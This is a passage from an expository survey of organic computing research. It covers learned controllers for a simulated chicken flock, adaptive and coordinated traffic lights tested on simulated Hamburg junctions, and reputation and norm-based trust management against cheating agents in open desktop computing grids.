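|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity 20 | 179 | 177 | 169 | 223 | 241 | 241 |
| Intensity 50 | 114 | 91 | 215 | 312 | 341 | 351 |

With loud noise, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 more than doubled the deaths, and with the controller set to 0.5 or above, slightly more birds died than without it. By then the victim has probably lost so much energy that the noise itself can kill it. Quieter noise saved fewer birds when it came early but did less harm when it came late.

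A forecast might have helped the controller act in time. Richter describes a predictor that warns of clusters by extending each bird's path in a straight line, but did not use it in the experiments. The search may also have missed better fixed rules, because it covered no intensities above 50 and no durations under five ticks.

### Learning when to make a noise

Richter then let XCS, the rule-learning method, choose the signal. With 90 signals, made up of 15 durations and six intensities, it did not improve within a million ticks. It improved with up to 39 signals and learned best with 15, which lasted five to nine ticks and had an intensity of 0 (silence), 10 or 20. This set excluded the loud noise used by the best fixed rule, so the fairest comparison for XCS is the best fixed rule with an intensity of no more than 20.

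| Controller | Average deaths in 10,000 ticks |
|---|---|
| None | 336 |
| Best fixed rule, intensity up to 20 | 166.4 |
| XCS, acting at all times | 160.1 |
| Best fixed rule, intensity up to 50 | 91.0 |
| XCS, acting only above preset thresholds | 80.8 |

Each result for a fixed rule or XCS is an average over 20 runs. XCS started without any rules, and 23 birds died in the first 1,000 ticks, compared with 17 under the quiet fixed rule. XCS had caught up by 7,500 ticks, and over a million ticks it averaged 12.2 deaths per 1,000 ticks, compared with 17.7 for the quiet rule. XCS kept trying random actions until the end of each run, so exploration caused some of the deaths. But only about 9 birds died per 1,000 ticks under the loud fixed rule, so excluding loud noise to make learning feasible also ruled out a better solution.

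According to Richter, XCS intervened more than twice as often as the quiet fixed rule. This count probably includes the times when XCS chose silence. XCS starts a new action as soon as the last one ends, so if every action counts and lasts seven ticks on average, there would be about 143 interventions per 1,000 ticks, close to the actual count of 140.

XCS also had little information to learn from. The reward for an action was 40, minus 10 for every bird that died during it. Most actions ended without a death, so most earned the full 40 whether or not they had helped. Richter prints a sample of ten learned rules, and all ten predict a reward of 40. Two of them apply to the same situation, but the action is noise in one and silence in the other.

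The version that acted only above preset thresholds had the fewest deaths, although it was limited to the same 15 signals. Richter attributes this to prior knowledge, since the designer specifies which situations are critical and XCS only has to learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the best thresholds, 0.1 for both coordinates, excluded very little, since forty agents scattered at random score about 0.12. Deaths rose to 101 when both thresholds were raised to 0.2, and to 140 at 0.3.

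This version also used a different reward, which grew with the time the flock stayed below the thresholds after a signal and included a penalty for deaths. XCS could therefore distinguish a signal that kept the birds apart for 40 ticks from one that worked for only five. Some of the improvement may be due to this more informative reward, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. Designers also need preliminary experiments to find the preset thresholds, and the death count does not reflect this extra work. Richter therefore considered the comparison with plain XCS unfair.

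Dividing the task among several XCSs could also speed up learning. When one XCS chose the duration and another the intensity, learning was slower at first, probably because the right duration depends on the intensity. Giving each of the three indicators its own XCS and averaging the signals they proposed worked better. A hierarchy also learned faster than a single XCS. Three XCSs each used one indicator to decide for or against noise, and a fourth used their decisions to choose the signal.

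### Why testing rules in a perfect model barely helped

In an unfamiliar situation, plain XCS creates 15 new rules, one for each signal, and gives them all the same arbitrary initial rating. Richter added a level 2 that first tried each signal once in an exact copy of the simulation. The number of deaths in the copy determined each new rule's predicted reward. Richter used an exact copy because he wanted to show what two-level learning could achieve under ideal conditions.

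It brought almost no improvement. Deaths differed from those under plain XCS by only one or two per 1,000 ticks, and the number of interventions did not improve.

One reason is that the three indicators do not include the birds' energy. Suppose level 2 tests a signal when the victim still has 70 units, and the bird survives. The new rule records only the emergence values and the signal. Later the same values occur when the victim has 10 units left, so the controller uses the same signal, which kills the bird. A more accurate model could not have prevented this, because the observer's description left out the birds' energy. Level 2 could have tested each signal on several flocks with the same indicators but different energy levels, which would at least have shown how much the outcome varied.

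The coarse reward also caused trouble here. If none of the 15 signals killed a bird in its single test, all 15 rules received the same rating, and level 1 had to choose among them more or less at random. The initial ratings also lost their influence as XCS replaced them with ratings based on experience.

The design was weaker than the two-level learning that other organic computing projects use. Level 2 only supplied starting values for all 15 signals. It did not search for good actions or discard bad ones, so level 1 could still try any signal on the live flock. XCS also kept creating rules by mutation and recombination without testing them in the model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better starting values add little when there are only a few actions. It provides much less evidence about screening out dangerous actions, the main reason for having a level 2. Richter called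 for further tests in settings where a system cannot learn purely by trial and error.

### Another way to measure crowding

The entropy indicators can have the same values for a tight cluster and a scattered group. To check whether this was harming the controller's performance, Richter replaced the indicators with a simpler measure designed for this flock. It divides the cage into nine squares of 10 by 10 cells and finds the one with the most birds. The controller then makes its noise at the centre of the cluster in that square instead of at the centre of the whole flock.

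The density measure may have had a small advantage early on, but the entropy version ended with fewer deaths and a similar number of interventions. Richter concluded that the objections to the entropy measure were mainly theoretical here, because the birds rarely form the patterns that would mislead the observer.

This does not make entropy the better measure of crowding in general. The density measure also has a weakness, because a cluster where four squares meet looks like four small groups. It ignores the birds' headings too, and changing the measure moved the noise elsewhere. Neither measure gives the controller information about energy.

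### From chickens to machines

Richter conceded that the flock has no obvious technical purpose, but argued that the results should apply to similar groups of agents, such as cleaning or weeding robots. A simulated flock allows experiments that would be unacceptable elsewhere. The search for fixed rules alone took 12,960 runs, and hundreds of birds died in many of them. The researcher also knows every rule the birds follow and can copy their world exactly, so the failure of level 2 can't be blamed on an inaccurate model, as it probably would be with a real system.

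The simulation cannot show that noise would protect real chickens, which might get used to it. Nor does it show that the task needed machine learning. Richter thought a very simple feedback controller might be enough, making a lot of noise when the birds crowd together and less if deaths rise. A learning controller would be more useful if conditions changed, but the flock size, the cage and the birds' rules stayed the same throughout the runs, so the experiments did not test robustness, organic computing's main aim. Richter proposed a future test with a faulty loudspeaker, which would produce a short, quiet noise when the controller ordered a longer, louder one.

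Simulated lifts provide better evidence that the architecture works for more than chickens. If every lift in a building answers the nearest call in its direction of travel, the lifts tend to end up moving together, like one large lift, and passengers wait longer. Richter and colleagues used an observer to detect this bunching and a controller that hid some calls from the lifts that had fallen behind. Those lifts made fewer stops and caught up, and the group's performance improved significantly. As with the chickens, the controller changed what the agents sensed without changing their rules. However, the observer used a measure designed for bunching, and the controller did not learn. The tests covered only traffic between floors, so they do not show whether the method would work in the morning rush, when nearly everyone gets in at the lobby.

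## Controlling urban traffic lights

Unlike the constant conditions Richter's chickens lived under, road traffic changes by the hour and sometimes without warning. On 27 June 2010, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe fell sharply while Germany played England in the football World Cup. Prothmann uses this example to show the limits of switching between prepared signal plans on a timetable.

Prothmann in Karlsruhe developed Organic Traffic Control with Sven Tomforde and Fabian Rochner in Hannover. Each junction has its own observer and controller, and neighbouring junctions can form green waves with or without help from a regional control centre.

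### A junction that revises its own signal plan

The system under observation and control is a standard traffic light controller, which switches the lights and keeps its built-in safety mechanisms. In the tests it used fixed-time plans, which repeat the same sequence of phases in every cycle. In each phase, some streams of traffic have a green light and the others wait.

The observer uses detectors in the road to estimate how many vehicles per hour each set of lights is serving. These flows describe the situation. The controller sets the length of each phase and of the whole cycle. It cannot change the order of the phases, the transitions between them or the minimum green times, so every plan it can choose is safe for pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers.

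The controller tries to minimize the average delay per vehicle,

t = Σ M<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub> / Σ M<sub>i</sub>

where M<sub>i</sub> is the flow through one set of lights and t<sub>i</sub> is the average delay there. If 600 cars an hour on the main road wait 20 seconds each and 200 on the side road wait 40 seconds, the average is 25 seconds. The controller can therefore improve its score by making a few drivers on a side road wait longer. Waiting pedestrians do not affect the score at all. They are sure of a green light in every cycle, and no cycle can last more than 120 seconds, but within these limits the controller has no reason to shorten their wait.

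Level 2 of the junction's two-level learning can score candidate plans in two ways. Webster's formula, a standard approximation, estimates delay from the flows and green times. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same plan, but it only works for fixed-time signals. AIMSUN, a program that simulates individual vehicles, can handle other kinds of signals and other goals, but it is much slower.

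Prothmann tried three widths for the margin that a new rule covers around the observed flows, using a simulated six-hour morning at one junction:

| Margin, in vehicles per hour and lane | Average delay | Searches by level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.7 s | 85 |
| 60 | 23.0 s | 53 |
| 80 | 23.7 s | 36 |

Prothmann chose 60, because the narrowest margin saved only 0.3 seconds per vehicle and needed about 60% more searches.

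### Tests on two simulated Hamburg junctions

Prothmann modelled two junctions in Hamburg, K7 and K3. K7 has three arms, while K3 has four and carries more traffic. The traffic volumes came from a census of an ordinary working day. For comparison, Prothmann used the signal plans that the city ran at these junctions, one for the morning and one for the afternoon.

Each run covered three days, each from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. The controller started the first day without any rules and kept what it had learned for the next two. Prothmann repeated the run ten times with different random arrivals. The table shows how much the controller reduced the average delay compared with the city's plans.

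| Junction and method of scoring plans | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7, Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| K7, AIMSUN | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| K3, Webster's formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| K3, AIMSUN | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

Most of the improvement came on the first day, so it must be due mainly to the searches on level 2. The controller's memory mostly saved computation. At K7, for example, searches with AIMSUN fell from 131 on the first day to 29 on the third. However, all three days used the same census, so the later days brought few new situations.

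The results with Webster's formula are more convincing than those with AIMSUN, because AIMSUN also simulated the live junction. Searches with AIMSUN did slightly better in most cases, but Prothmann attributes this mainly to a larger rule table and additional searches. Neither model had been calibrated against real driving in Hamburg.

The city's plans were a fairly weak baseline. At K7, the organic controller did much better than the city's plan before the morning rush, when traffic was light but the plan used a cycle suited to heavy traffic. During the rush, it did only slightly better. A third fixed plan for the early morning might have achieved some of this improvement, but Prothmann did not test one. The real K3 also adjusts some of its green times to passing traffic, whereas the model always gave these lights their longest green. Prothmann expected this simplification to have little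 effect because it involved at most four of the junction's 25 sets of lights.

At K3, the organic controller did slightly worse than the city's plan at the start of the morning rush. The observer averages the flow over the last ten cycles to smooth out random variation, so it reacts late when traffic builds up quickly. With a 90-second cycle, the average covers 15 minutes. If the flow climbs steadily from 1,000 to 1,600 vehicles an hour in that time, the average is about 1,300, and the controller picks a plan for lighter traffic than there is by then. Averaging over fewer cycles would speed up the reaction but smooth out less of the random variation. Prothmann suggested using records of earlier days to anticipate the rush, but left the predictor out of the tests.

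Both junctions would need extra detectors to measure all the flows, so part of the benefit depends on equipment that the city's plans do not require. The tests also included no accident, lane closure or football match. They show that the controller can improve on two fixed plans on an ordinary day, but not how quickly traffic would recover after a disruption, which is the main test of an organic system.

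The "Tests at busy junctions in Hamburg" mentioned in the press report *Organic traffic lights* (2009) were probably simulations of those junctions rather than street trials. Prothmann's dissertation, which appeared two years later, states that its experiments were simulations and that a real-world evaluation was beyond its scope.

### Green waves without a control centre

A junction that minimizes its own delay may release a column of cars that reaches the next light as it turns red. To prevent this, Prothmann and colleagues developed a method that lets neighbouring junctions coordinate green waves by exchanging messages.

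1. Each junction identifies its busiest movement, such as straight on from west to east, and asks the junction those cars come from to be its partner. A junction that receives several requests accepts the one from the junction its own busiest movement leads to. Junctions left without a partner try again with their next busiest movement.
2. The partners agree on a common cycle length, because their signals would otherwise drift apart. Each works out the cycle it would choose alone, and all of them adopt the longest. A cycle that is somewhat too long adds a little delay, but one that is too short can cause the delay to rise steeply.
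3. Each junction calculates its offset, which is how long after the first junction its green phase for the wave should start.

The formula for the offset is

o<sub>i</sub> = (o<sub>i−1</sub> + d<sub>i−1,i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>) mod C

where d is the driving time from the previous junction, q is the time needed to clear cars already queuing, and C is the common cycle. Suppose the cycle is 80 seconds and the first junction has an offset of 0. If the second is 25 seconds away and its queue takes 5 seconds to clear, its offset is 20 seconds. If the third is another 30 seconds away and its queue takes 4 seconds, its offset is 46 seconds. The queue then starts moving just before the column arrives.

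The junctions check the arrangement every five minutes. If a different movement has become the busiest, they search for new partners. Smaller changes in traffic may only require a new cycle length or a new plan at one junction. Every change briefly disrupts the wave, so the junctions do not make changes for small improvements. In the main tests, they changed the common cycle only if the new one differed by more than two seconds, and a junction changed its own plan within the wave only if the predicted saving was more than ten seconds of delay per vehicle.

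Prothmann tested the method on a simulated grid of six junctions, with two roads running east–west and three running north–south. The heaviest traffic went east for two hours and then west for two hours. Compared with organic junctions that did not coordinate, the green waves reduced stops by 9.3% and fuel consumption by 6.1% but did not change average travel time.

Coordination did not improve travel time because it makes most junctions run a longer cycle than they would alone, so vehicles outside the wave wait longer. It also limits how freely the junctions can respond to local changes. Drivers going against the main flow stopped more often and took longer than without coordination. When the main direction reversed, stops and travel times rose until the junctions had set up new waves.

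### When local choices block a better plan

Choosing partners locally can produce a poor arrangement for the whole network, because a green wave in one direction usually rules out waves that cross it. Prothmann designed a second test to exploit this weakness. It used the same grid, but the busiest stream now ran south along the middle road, with 1,035 vehicles an hour. The other two southbound streams carried 430 each, and the two eastbound streams 775 each.

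The junctions gave a green wave to the busiest stream, which ran south. This ruled out waves on both eastbound roads, so the junctions coordinated the other two southbound roads as well. But a southbound car passes only two junctions, and a wave helps it only at the second, because cars reach the first at random times. The southbound waves could therefore help at most 1,035 + 430 + 430 = 1,895 times an hour. An eastbound car passes three junctions and benefits at two of them, so eastbound waves could help 2 × (775 + 775) = 3,100 times an hour.

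To find the better arrangement, Prothmann added a Regional Manager, a program that collects traffic flow data from all the junctions. It starts with the busiest movement in the network and extends it in both directions into a longer stream, then repeats this with the remaining movements. It then groups non-conflicting streams into possible arrangements and picks the one that should help the most vehicles. The manager replaces only the first step of the local method, so the junctions still negotiate the cycle length, calculate the offsets and choose their own plans.

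In this test, the traffic reversed direction after two hours, and both methods adapted. Their results over the four hours, compared with uncoordinated organic junctions, were as follows.

| | Local method alone | With the Regional Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Streams coordinated in the first half | three southbound | two eastbound |
| Stops | −7.6% | −15.7% |
| Fuel consumption | −3.8% | −8.9% |
| Travel time | −2.4% | +0.6% |

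The manager doubled the reduction in stops, but travel time was slightly better without it. In this case, a city would choose the manager to reduce fuel use and pollution, but not if it cared only about travel time. The manager selects streams by how many vehicles can avoid a stop, and does not calculate how much time the other vehicles lose.

The result is weak evidence of how much a Regional Manager would help in an ordinary city, because Prothmann chose the traffic to make the local method go wrong. In the first test, the junctions had already found the main east–west streams by themselves, so a manager would have had less to correct. The manager can also make mistakes, because its quick search does not guarantee the best arrangement and its data show how many cars make each turn but not their complete routes. It might join two heavy flows into one stream even though most cars in the first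 turn off before reaching the second.

Regional control requires a control centre and a connection to every junction, but an ordinary PC can handle several dozen junctions, and data only has to be sent every few minutes. If the manager fails, the junctions can go back to choosing partners locally.

### Lights that coordinate through the traffic itself

Traffic lights can also coordinate without learning or exchanging messages. *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (Gershenson, 2012) describes one such method, first published in 2005. At every time step, each red light adds the number of cars approaching or waiting to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the light turns green and the total returns to zero. With a threshold of 41, a single car waits 41 steps, while a group of five waits nine.

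Single cars therefore wait long enough for others to join them, and these groups, or platoons, turn lights green more quickly. A large platoon may get a green light before it reaches the junction. The platoons leave gaps in which crossing platoons can pass, so the lights influence one another through the traffic. Gershenson discovered the rule through a programming error.

In heavy traffic the totals reach the threshold so quickly that the lights switch constantly and break up the platoons. Gershenson fixed this with a minimum green time. In a simulated grid of 100 junctions, this version had better average results over all traffic densities than two fixed timing schemes. At some densities no car had to stop. This perfect coordination occurred only when cars leaving one edge of the grid reappeared at the opposite edge and could not turn at junctions, but the method still did well without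 these simplifications.

Day and Bullock (2016), in *Investigation of Self-Organizing Traffic Signal Control with Graphical Signal Performance Measures*, tested a modified version on a more realistic model of ten junctions in central Anderson, Indiana, and compared it with coordinated signals that could adjust their green times to passing traffic. Engineers' software had optimized the coordinated signals for one set of traffic volumes. They also tested a second set with more north–south traffic. The table gives the total delay, in vehicle-hours per hour, under the coordinated signals and then the self-organizing ones.

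| | Planned volumes | Changed volumes |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian phases | 53.1 → 32.8 (−38%) | 113.4 → 50.0 (−56%) |
| Pedestrian phase with every green | 40.9 → 56.7 (+39%) | 75.6 → 71.4 (−6%) |

Self-organization worked well when the lights could switch quickly, about every 16 to 20 seconds. Allowing pedestrians enough time to cross roughly doubled the cycle and removed most of this flexibility. Giving them that time with every green is an extreme case, though common in city centres during business hours. The 56% reduction is also less impressive than it looks, because the coordinated signals did unusually badly in that case, with green phases on some side streets ending before the platoons arrived.

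In both rows, the self-organizing lights performed better relative to the coordinated ones when traffic differed from the plan. The Hamburg tests lack this kind of evidence because their traffic followed an ordinary working day. However, Prothmann's controller kept the minimum green times throughout, so the reductions in delay at K7 and K3 already allow for them. The percentages from the two studies cannot show which method is better because the studies used different road networks and different signals for comparison.

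Gershenson's method is much simpler and needs no model, rule table or communication between junctions. Prothmann objects that lights controlled by platoons are hard for road users and planners to predict, and that they need detectors that register approaching cars early. An organic junction keeps a regular cycle and an explicit plan that an engineer can inspect.

Much of the current research on learning traffic lights uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns through trial and error, usually in a simulator. Once trained, the network can respond immediately, whereas an organic junction may need several minutes to find a plan for an unfamiliar situation. But the network's choice of phase is harder to interpret than the organic junction's rules, which link certain traffic flows to a signal plan. Training in advance may also miss situations that occur later, so Prothmann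 had the junction search for plans during operation.

### Was the organic system ever deployed?

Organic Traffic Control is not known to have run a real junction. Prothmann thought this was technically feasible, but a trial would have required close collaboration with a signal-controller manufacturer. Each junction would need suitable detectors and a small computer powerful enough to run the searches. Green waves would also require synchronized clocks and communication links.

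In *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, Sommer later noted that the system still could not forecast traffic, detect congestion or give priority to buses and trams. Sommer proposed giving level 2 the predicted traffic instead of the current traffic, so that a plan would be ready when needed. This could help with the slow reaction to the morning rush. Sommer also wanted the system to direct drivers around accidents, but warned that if most of them followed the same advice, they could jam the alternative route. The paper does not mention any installation on the street.

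Research continued at Kiel University, where Tomforde, Ohl and Thomsen worked on green waves that take traffic incidents into account (*Incident-Aware Distributed Signal Systems in Self-Organised Traffic Control Systems*). The Hamburg tests had left out such incidents.

Organic Traffic Control has no known deployment, but cities have used SCOOT, a centralized adaptive system, for decades, and other research groups have tried decentralized systems on real streets. Organic Traffic Control could begin in assistance mode, with the controller only recommending plans. Engineers could then check whether the detectors measure the flows well enough and whether the recommended plans make sense. To find out whether the plans reduce delay, the city would have to let the controller use them.

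## Managing trust among self-interested agents

A city that installs organic traffic lights owns every junction, so one junction's controller has no reason to mislead its neighbours, although it may misjudge the traffic. Most case studies in the DFG's priority programme similarly assumed that the developer directly controlled every agent, as Steghöfer and Reif point out in *Die Guten, die Bösen und die Vertrauenswürdigen* ("The good, the bad and the trustworthy").

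In an open system, agents with different owners join and leave freely. The designer cannot inspect their code or give them orders, and some will exploit the rest. Deliberate misconduct can be harder to detect than a fault. A broken temperature sensor often gives constant or impossible readings, which a fixed check can catch. Kantert and colleagues describe an attacker who overheats a room by making the sensors report that it is cold. To detect this, the observer has to compare the readings with the outside temperature and with earlier values.

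The DFG funded OC-Trust, a research unit on such problems, from 2009 to 2017, according to the DFG's *FOR 1085* project record. Groups in Augsburg and Hannover took part. *Trustworthy Open Self-Organising Systems*, a summary of the results by Reif, Anders and colleagues, explicitly drops the assumption that agents mean well. One case study concerns power plants, whose forecasts may be unreliable. Another, the Trusted Desktop Grid, concerns computers that may cheat one another.

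### Trading computing time

In a desktop grid, people use the spare capacity of one another's computers. A typical job is rendering an animated film, because different computers can calculate the frames independently. Each piece of a job is called a work unit. An agent on every computer sends out its owner's work units and decides whether to accept other people's. The agent benefits from getting its own results quickly, but not from working for others unless it gets something in return.

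Klejnowski, Niemann and colleagues (2014), in *Using Trusted Communities to Improve the Speedup of Agents*, measure what an agent gains by its speedup:

S = time on its own computer / (time on the other computer + time wasted on failed attempts)

Suppose a work unit takes 60 minutes on the agent's own computer and 20 minutes on a faster one. If the first worker the agent asks does the job properly, the speedup is 3. If that worker refuses and finding another takes a minute, the speedup is still about 2.9. But if the first worker returns a wrong result after 20 minutes, the speedup falls to 1.5. After two wrong results it is 1, which is no faster than the agent doing the work itself, and agents that gain nothing from the grid will leave it.

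Kantert (2018), in *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, distinguishes five types of agent:

- Adaptive agents work for others with a good reputation, unless they are too busy.
- Freeriders submit work but refuse to do any.
- Egoists accept every request and return fake results.
- Cunning agents behave well at first and later cheat from time to time.
- Altruistic agents accept every job. This increases the grid's output, but they also work for known attackers, which makes it harder to isolate those attackers.

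When a result is much easier to check than to calculate, the submitter can spot a fake quickly. Otherwise, it has to send the same work unit to several workers and compare their answers. This is called replication, and it takes up capacity that other agents could have used.

### What trust covers

"Trust" can refer to quite different qualities of a system. Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010), in *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems*, divided it into six facets:

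- Functional correctness means that the system meets its specification when nothing unexpected disturbs it.
- Safety means that it cannot enter a state or produce an output that harms people, itself or its surroundings.
- Security means that nobody can misuse it to reveal or alter data without permission, or to impersonate someone else.
- Reliability means that it stays available during disturbances or partial failures, which engineers can express as, for example, the average time between failures.
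- Credibility is the belief that a partner is able and willing to cooperate as desired. It also covers whether a system communicates consistently and openly with its users.
- Usability means that people can operate it efficiently and keep control of it.

The grid research is mainly about credibility. A computer can be secure and in perfect working order and still belong to a freerider.

Steghöfer and colleagues also stress that trust depends on the context and on who is judging. You might trust a doctor to diagnose you but not to repair your car. Trust does not automatically pass from one agent to another, either. If C trusts A, and A trusts B, C may still have good reason to distrust B.

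### From ratings to reputation

After every interaction, each agent rates its partner from −1 to 1. An agent that has never dealt with a particular partner asks peers it trusts for their ratings. Combining all these ratings gives the partner's reputation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

A simple average would discourage useful work. Three ratings of 1 give a perfect reputation of 1, but three further ratings of 0.5 lower it to 0.75, even though all six are good. A rational agent with a perfect reputation would therefore turn down minor jobs. Kantert avoids this by keeping a running total p of good ratings and another, n, of bad ones. A good rating r changes them to

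p ← αp + (1 − α)r

n ← αn

For a bad rating, the totals swap roles, and the size of the rating goes into n. The reputation is

τ = (p − n)/(p + n)

The factor α determines how much weight the past keeps. Suppose α is 0.95 and an agent starts with a reputation of 0.5:

| Event | p | n | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| Refuses a job (−1) | 0.570 | 0.240 | 0.41 |
| Completes a minor job (+0.5) | 0.567 | 0.228 | 0.43 |
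| Completes an important job (+1) | 0.588 | 0.217 | 0.46 |

Every good rating now raises an agent's reputation unless it is already at the maximum of 1. Old ratings count for less as new ones arrive, so an agent can make up for past misconduct. Steghöfer and colleagues note that trust between people slowly weakens without contact, but under this formula an agent that stays away for a year keeps its reputation, because only new ratings change it.

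A good reputation gives an agent access to other people's computers. Agents prefer partners whose reputation is above a threshold. They deal with those between zero and the threshold only if they find no better partner, and refuse to work for agents below zero. A freerider therefore soon has to do all its own work. *Using Trust to reduce wasteful computation in open Desktop Grid Systems* (Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations in which this kind of mechanism improved the performance of cooperative agents and reduced that of uncooperative ones.

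A good reputation can also protect an agent that no longer deserves it. Kantert gives typical values of α between 0.95 and 0.999. If an agent has long earned only ratings of 1 and then refuses every job, its reputation falls below zero after 14 refusals at α = 0.95 and after 693 at α = 0.999. A high α protects honest agents from the occasional unfair rating but delays the response to a real change in behaviour. Klejnowski and colleagues call this problem over-confidence, and it was one of their reasons for adding a stricter form of cooperation.

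### Trusted communities

A trusted community is a group of agents that admits members by their record and drops costly safeguards among them. Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues, in *Trusted Community*, describe how one forms:

1. Agents trade work and rate one another until some of them trust each other mutually.
2. Each of these agents estimates whether membership would improve its results. An agent that does far more work than it gets done for it, or that has to ask many workers before one accepts, has the most to gain.
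3. Once enough agents want a community, they negotiate about who else should join, because they have not all dealt with the same partners. They then elect a manager.
4. Members work mainly with one another and regularly check whether membership is still worthwhile. If too many leave, the community dissolves.

Members commit to doing one another's work. If one refuses a job or fails to finish it, the manager can expel that member without waiting for its reputation to fall. The manager also looks for new members and tries to keep those that might leave, for instance by relieving them of management tasks. Each departure leaves fewer workers and more administration for the rest, which may cause others to leave.

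The manager is an ordinary, self-interested agent. Other members compensate it for managing by doing its computing work, and they elect a new manager if it leaves.

A community saves work mainly by avoiding replication. If outsiders send each frame of a film to three workers, 100 frames require 300 calculations, but inside a community they require 100. Workers report to the manager which units they have accepted, so that it can detect members who still send out duplicates and use up the spare capacity. But without replication there is no second result to compare, so a member that starts faking results may do more damage than an outsider. The manager can check members at random, periodically or on suspicion, although too many checks would cancel out the work saved.

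Klejnowski, Niemann and colleagues tested the communities in a simulated grid of 100 agents, some of which were freeriders or otherwise selfish. Each agent had an average of 21 jobs of 16 work units. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times each with no communities, at most one community, and any number of communities. The average speedup was lowest with no communities, higher with at most one, and highest with no limit, but it varied widely between runs under all three conditions.

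The improvement probably came from members' commitment to accept work and the quick expulsion of those who did not. It cannot have come from saved replication, because the agents in the runs without communities relied on reputation and did not replicate their work. The experiment did not test the communities against agents that planned their misconduct together.

### How agents can defeat the ratings

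Colluding attackers pretend to work for one another and give each other false positive ratings. If an attacker receives two false ratings of 1 for every genuine rating of −1, its reputation settles at about 0.33, which is high enough that other agents will still consider working for it. No single agent can detect the collusion from its own experience, because it sees only its own bad dealings and a record that looks fairly good. Attackers can also use their false reputations to join a trusted community, which usually breaks up soon afterwards.

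Cunning agents cheat without colluding with others. They work until their reputation reaches an upper limit, cheat until it falls to a lower one, then work again. With an α of 0.95 and ratings of 1 and −1, an agent that moves between 0.5 and 0.1 can refuse six requests for every twelve it completes. An honest agent that turns down a third of its requests because it is busy will have a similar reputation, so other agents cannot tell the two apart by reputation alone.

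Newcomers have no record, so the designer has to decide how much credit to give them. If they get too little, nobody will work with them and they cannot earn a reputation. If they get a generous amount, an attacker can use it up, leave and return under a new name. One norm in Kantert's grid gives workers a larger reward for completing jobs for agents with a low reputation. This helps honest newcomers get started, but it may also help attackers.

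The most damaging failure is what Kantert calls a trust breakdown:

1. A large group of freeriders joins at the same time and floods the grid with work, while refusing to do any.
2. Honest agents refuse the freeriders' requests, either to retaliate or because their queues are full.
3. The freeriders give them bad ratings for refusing, so the honest agents' reputations fall too.
4. Honest agents start to mistake one another for freeriders and stop cooperating. In the end, every agent works only for itself.

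Each agent acts for a good reason, yet the grid as a whole stops working and usually does not recover by itself. This is unwanted emergence, like the chickens' clusters. Overload can also harm the grid without any attackers. If agents submit more work than the grid can handle, waiting times grow until membership is no longer worthwhile and agents leave.

Existing trusted communities are fairly safe from a breakdown as long as the attackers are outside them. But new ones cannot form during a breakdown, because they require mutual trust.

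### Changing the norms at runtime

Kantert's solution adds an observer and controller above the agents. Because the controller cannot give orders to agents it does not own, it works through norms. A norm specifies how agents should rate a certain action in a certain situation, for example with a penalty for cancelling a job. The agents apply the norms themselves when they rate one another. They elect one agent to run the observer and controller, which Kantert calls the norm manager.

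The observer builds a network in which the agents are nodes and the links show who trusts whom. Freeriders trust the agents that have worked for them, but hardly any agents trust freeriders, so freeriders have few incoming links. Altruistic agents have the most. The observer also counts how many agents have a high, middling or low reputation. Many middling reputations suggest that newcomers have arrived or an attack has begun. If nearly all reputations are low, a trust breakdown has probably occurred. Even then, clusters in the network can show which agents belong together, because those agents keep trusting one another despite bad ratings from attackers.

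Kantert warns that punishing refusals more severely after a breakdown often makes things worse if most agents accept the penalties and refuse anyway. Lifting a penalty can work better. The norm manager can let agents refuse work from anyone who has not yet proved trustworthy, so that honest agents no longer lose reputation by turning freeriders away. This should be temporary because it also excludes honest newcomers. In an overload, the manager can instead temporarily require agents to submit fewer work units than they process.

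To deal with cunning agents, the manager looks for groups in suspicious positions in the network, then introduces a norm that lets others refuse agents whose behaviour is inconsistent. In Kantert's simulations, the grid isolated the cunning agents and recovered. Honest agents can still receive unfair ratings, for example when they refuse work because they are overloaded. They can defend themselves by showing a third party which agents' jobs they are working on. Kantert took the idea of settling disputes in a way that takes little effort from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

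Norms may need to change back after an attack, as in the sensor network whose nodes learned to avoid malicious neighbours. The nodes restored delivery by using longer routes, but then kept using them, sending about 107 packets where about 80 had been enough before. When Kantert's norm manager detected that delivery was stable again, it instructed the nodes to test a better-placed neighbour with one or two packets. If these arrived, the neighbour regained trust. Traffic returned to about 80 packets. Testing neighbours during the attack would have lost packets, and a single node could not detect in time whether the attack was over.

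Kantert also compared the approach with that of the Big and Ugly Rendering Project (BURP), a volunteer project that renders films. BURP sends every work unit to a fixed number of computers and accepts the majority's answer. Without attackers, the norm manager reduced replication and raised throughput by about 90%. Avoiding nearly all the duplicates would be enough to produce this gain if, for example, the fixed scheme calculates every frame twice. When attackers acted independently, throughput was still higher than BURP's and more of the results were correct.

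Nearly all results remained correct when colluding attackers made up no more than half of the agents. Above that share, BURP did slightly better. Neither method helps much once attackers outvote honest agents, because the false answer is then the majority's answer. Norms have the same weakness, since they work only while most agents apply them. An attacker who won the election for norm manager could also change the norms for everyone.

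## Running decentralized power plants as self-organizing groups

A computing grid can repeat a failed job later, but an electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Any difference pushes the grid's frequency away from its intended value. Wind and solar plants produce what the weather allows, so controllable plants have to cover the rest of the demand, called the residual load. If a town needs 10 MW and its solar panels produce 4 MW, the residual load is 6 MW.

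Controllable plants cannot change their output at will. A black coal plant that has been off for more than two days needs at least four hours to start, and many plants cannot run below a minimum output. Operators therefore schedule them in advance, usually in steps of 15 minutes, using forecasts that may be wrong.

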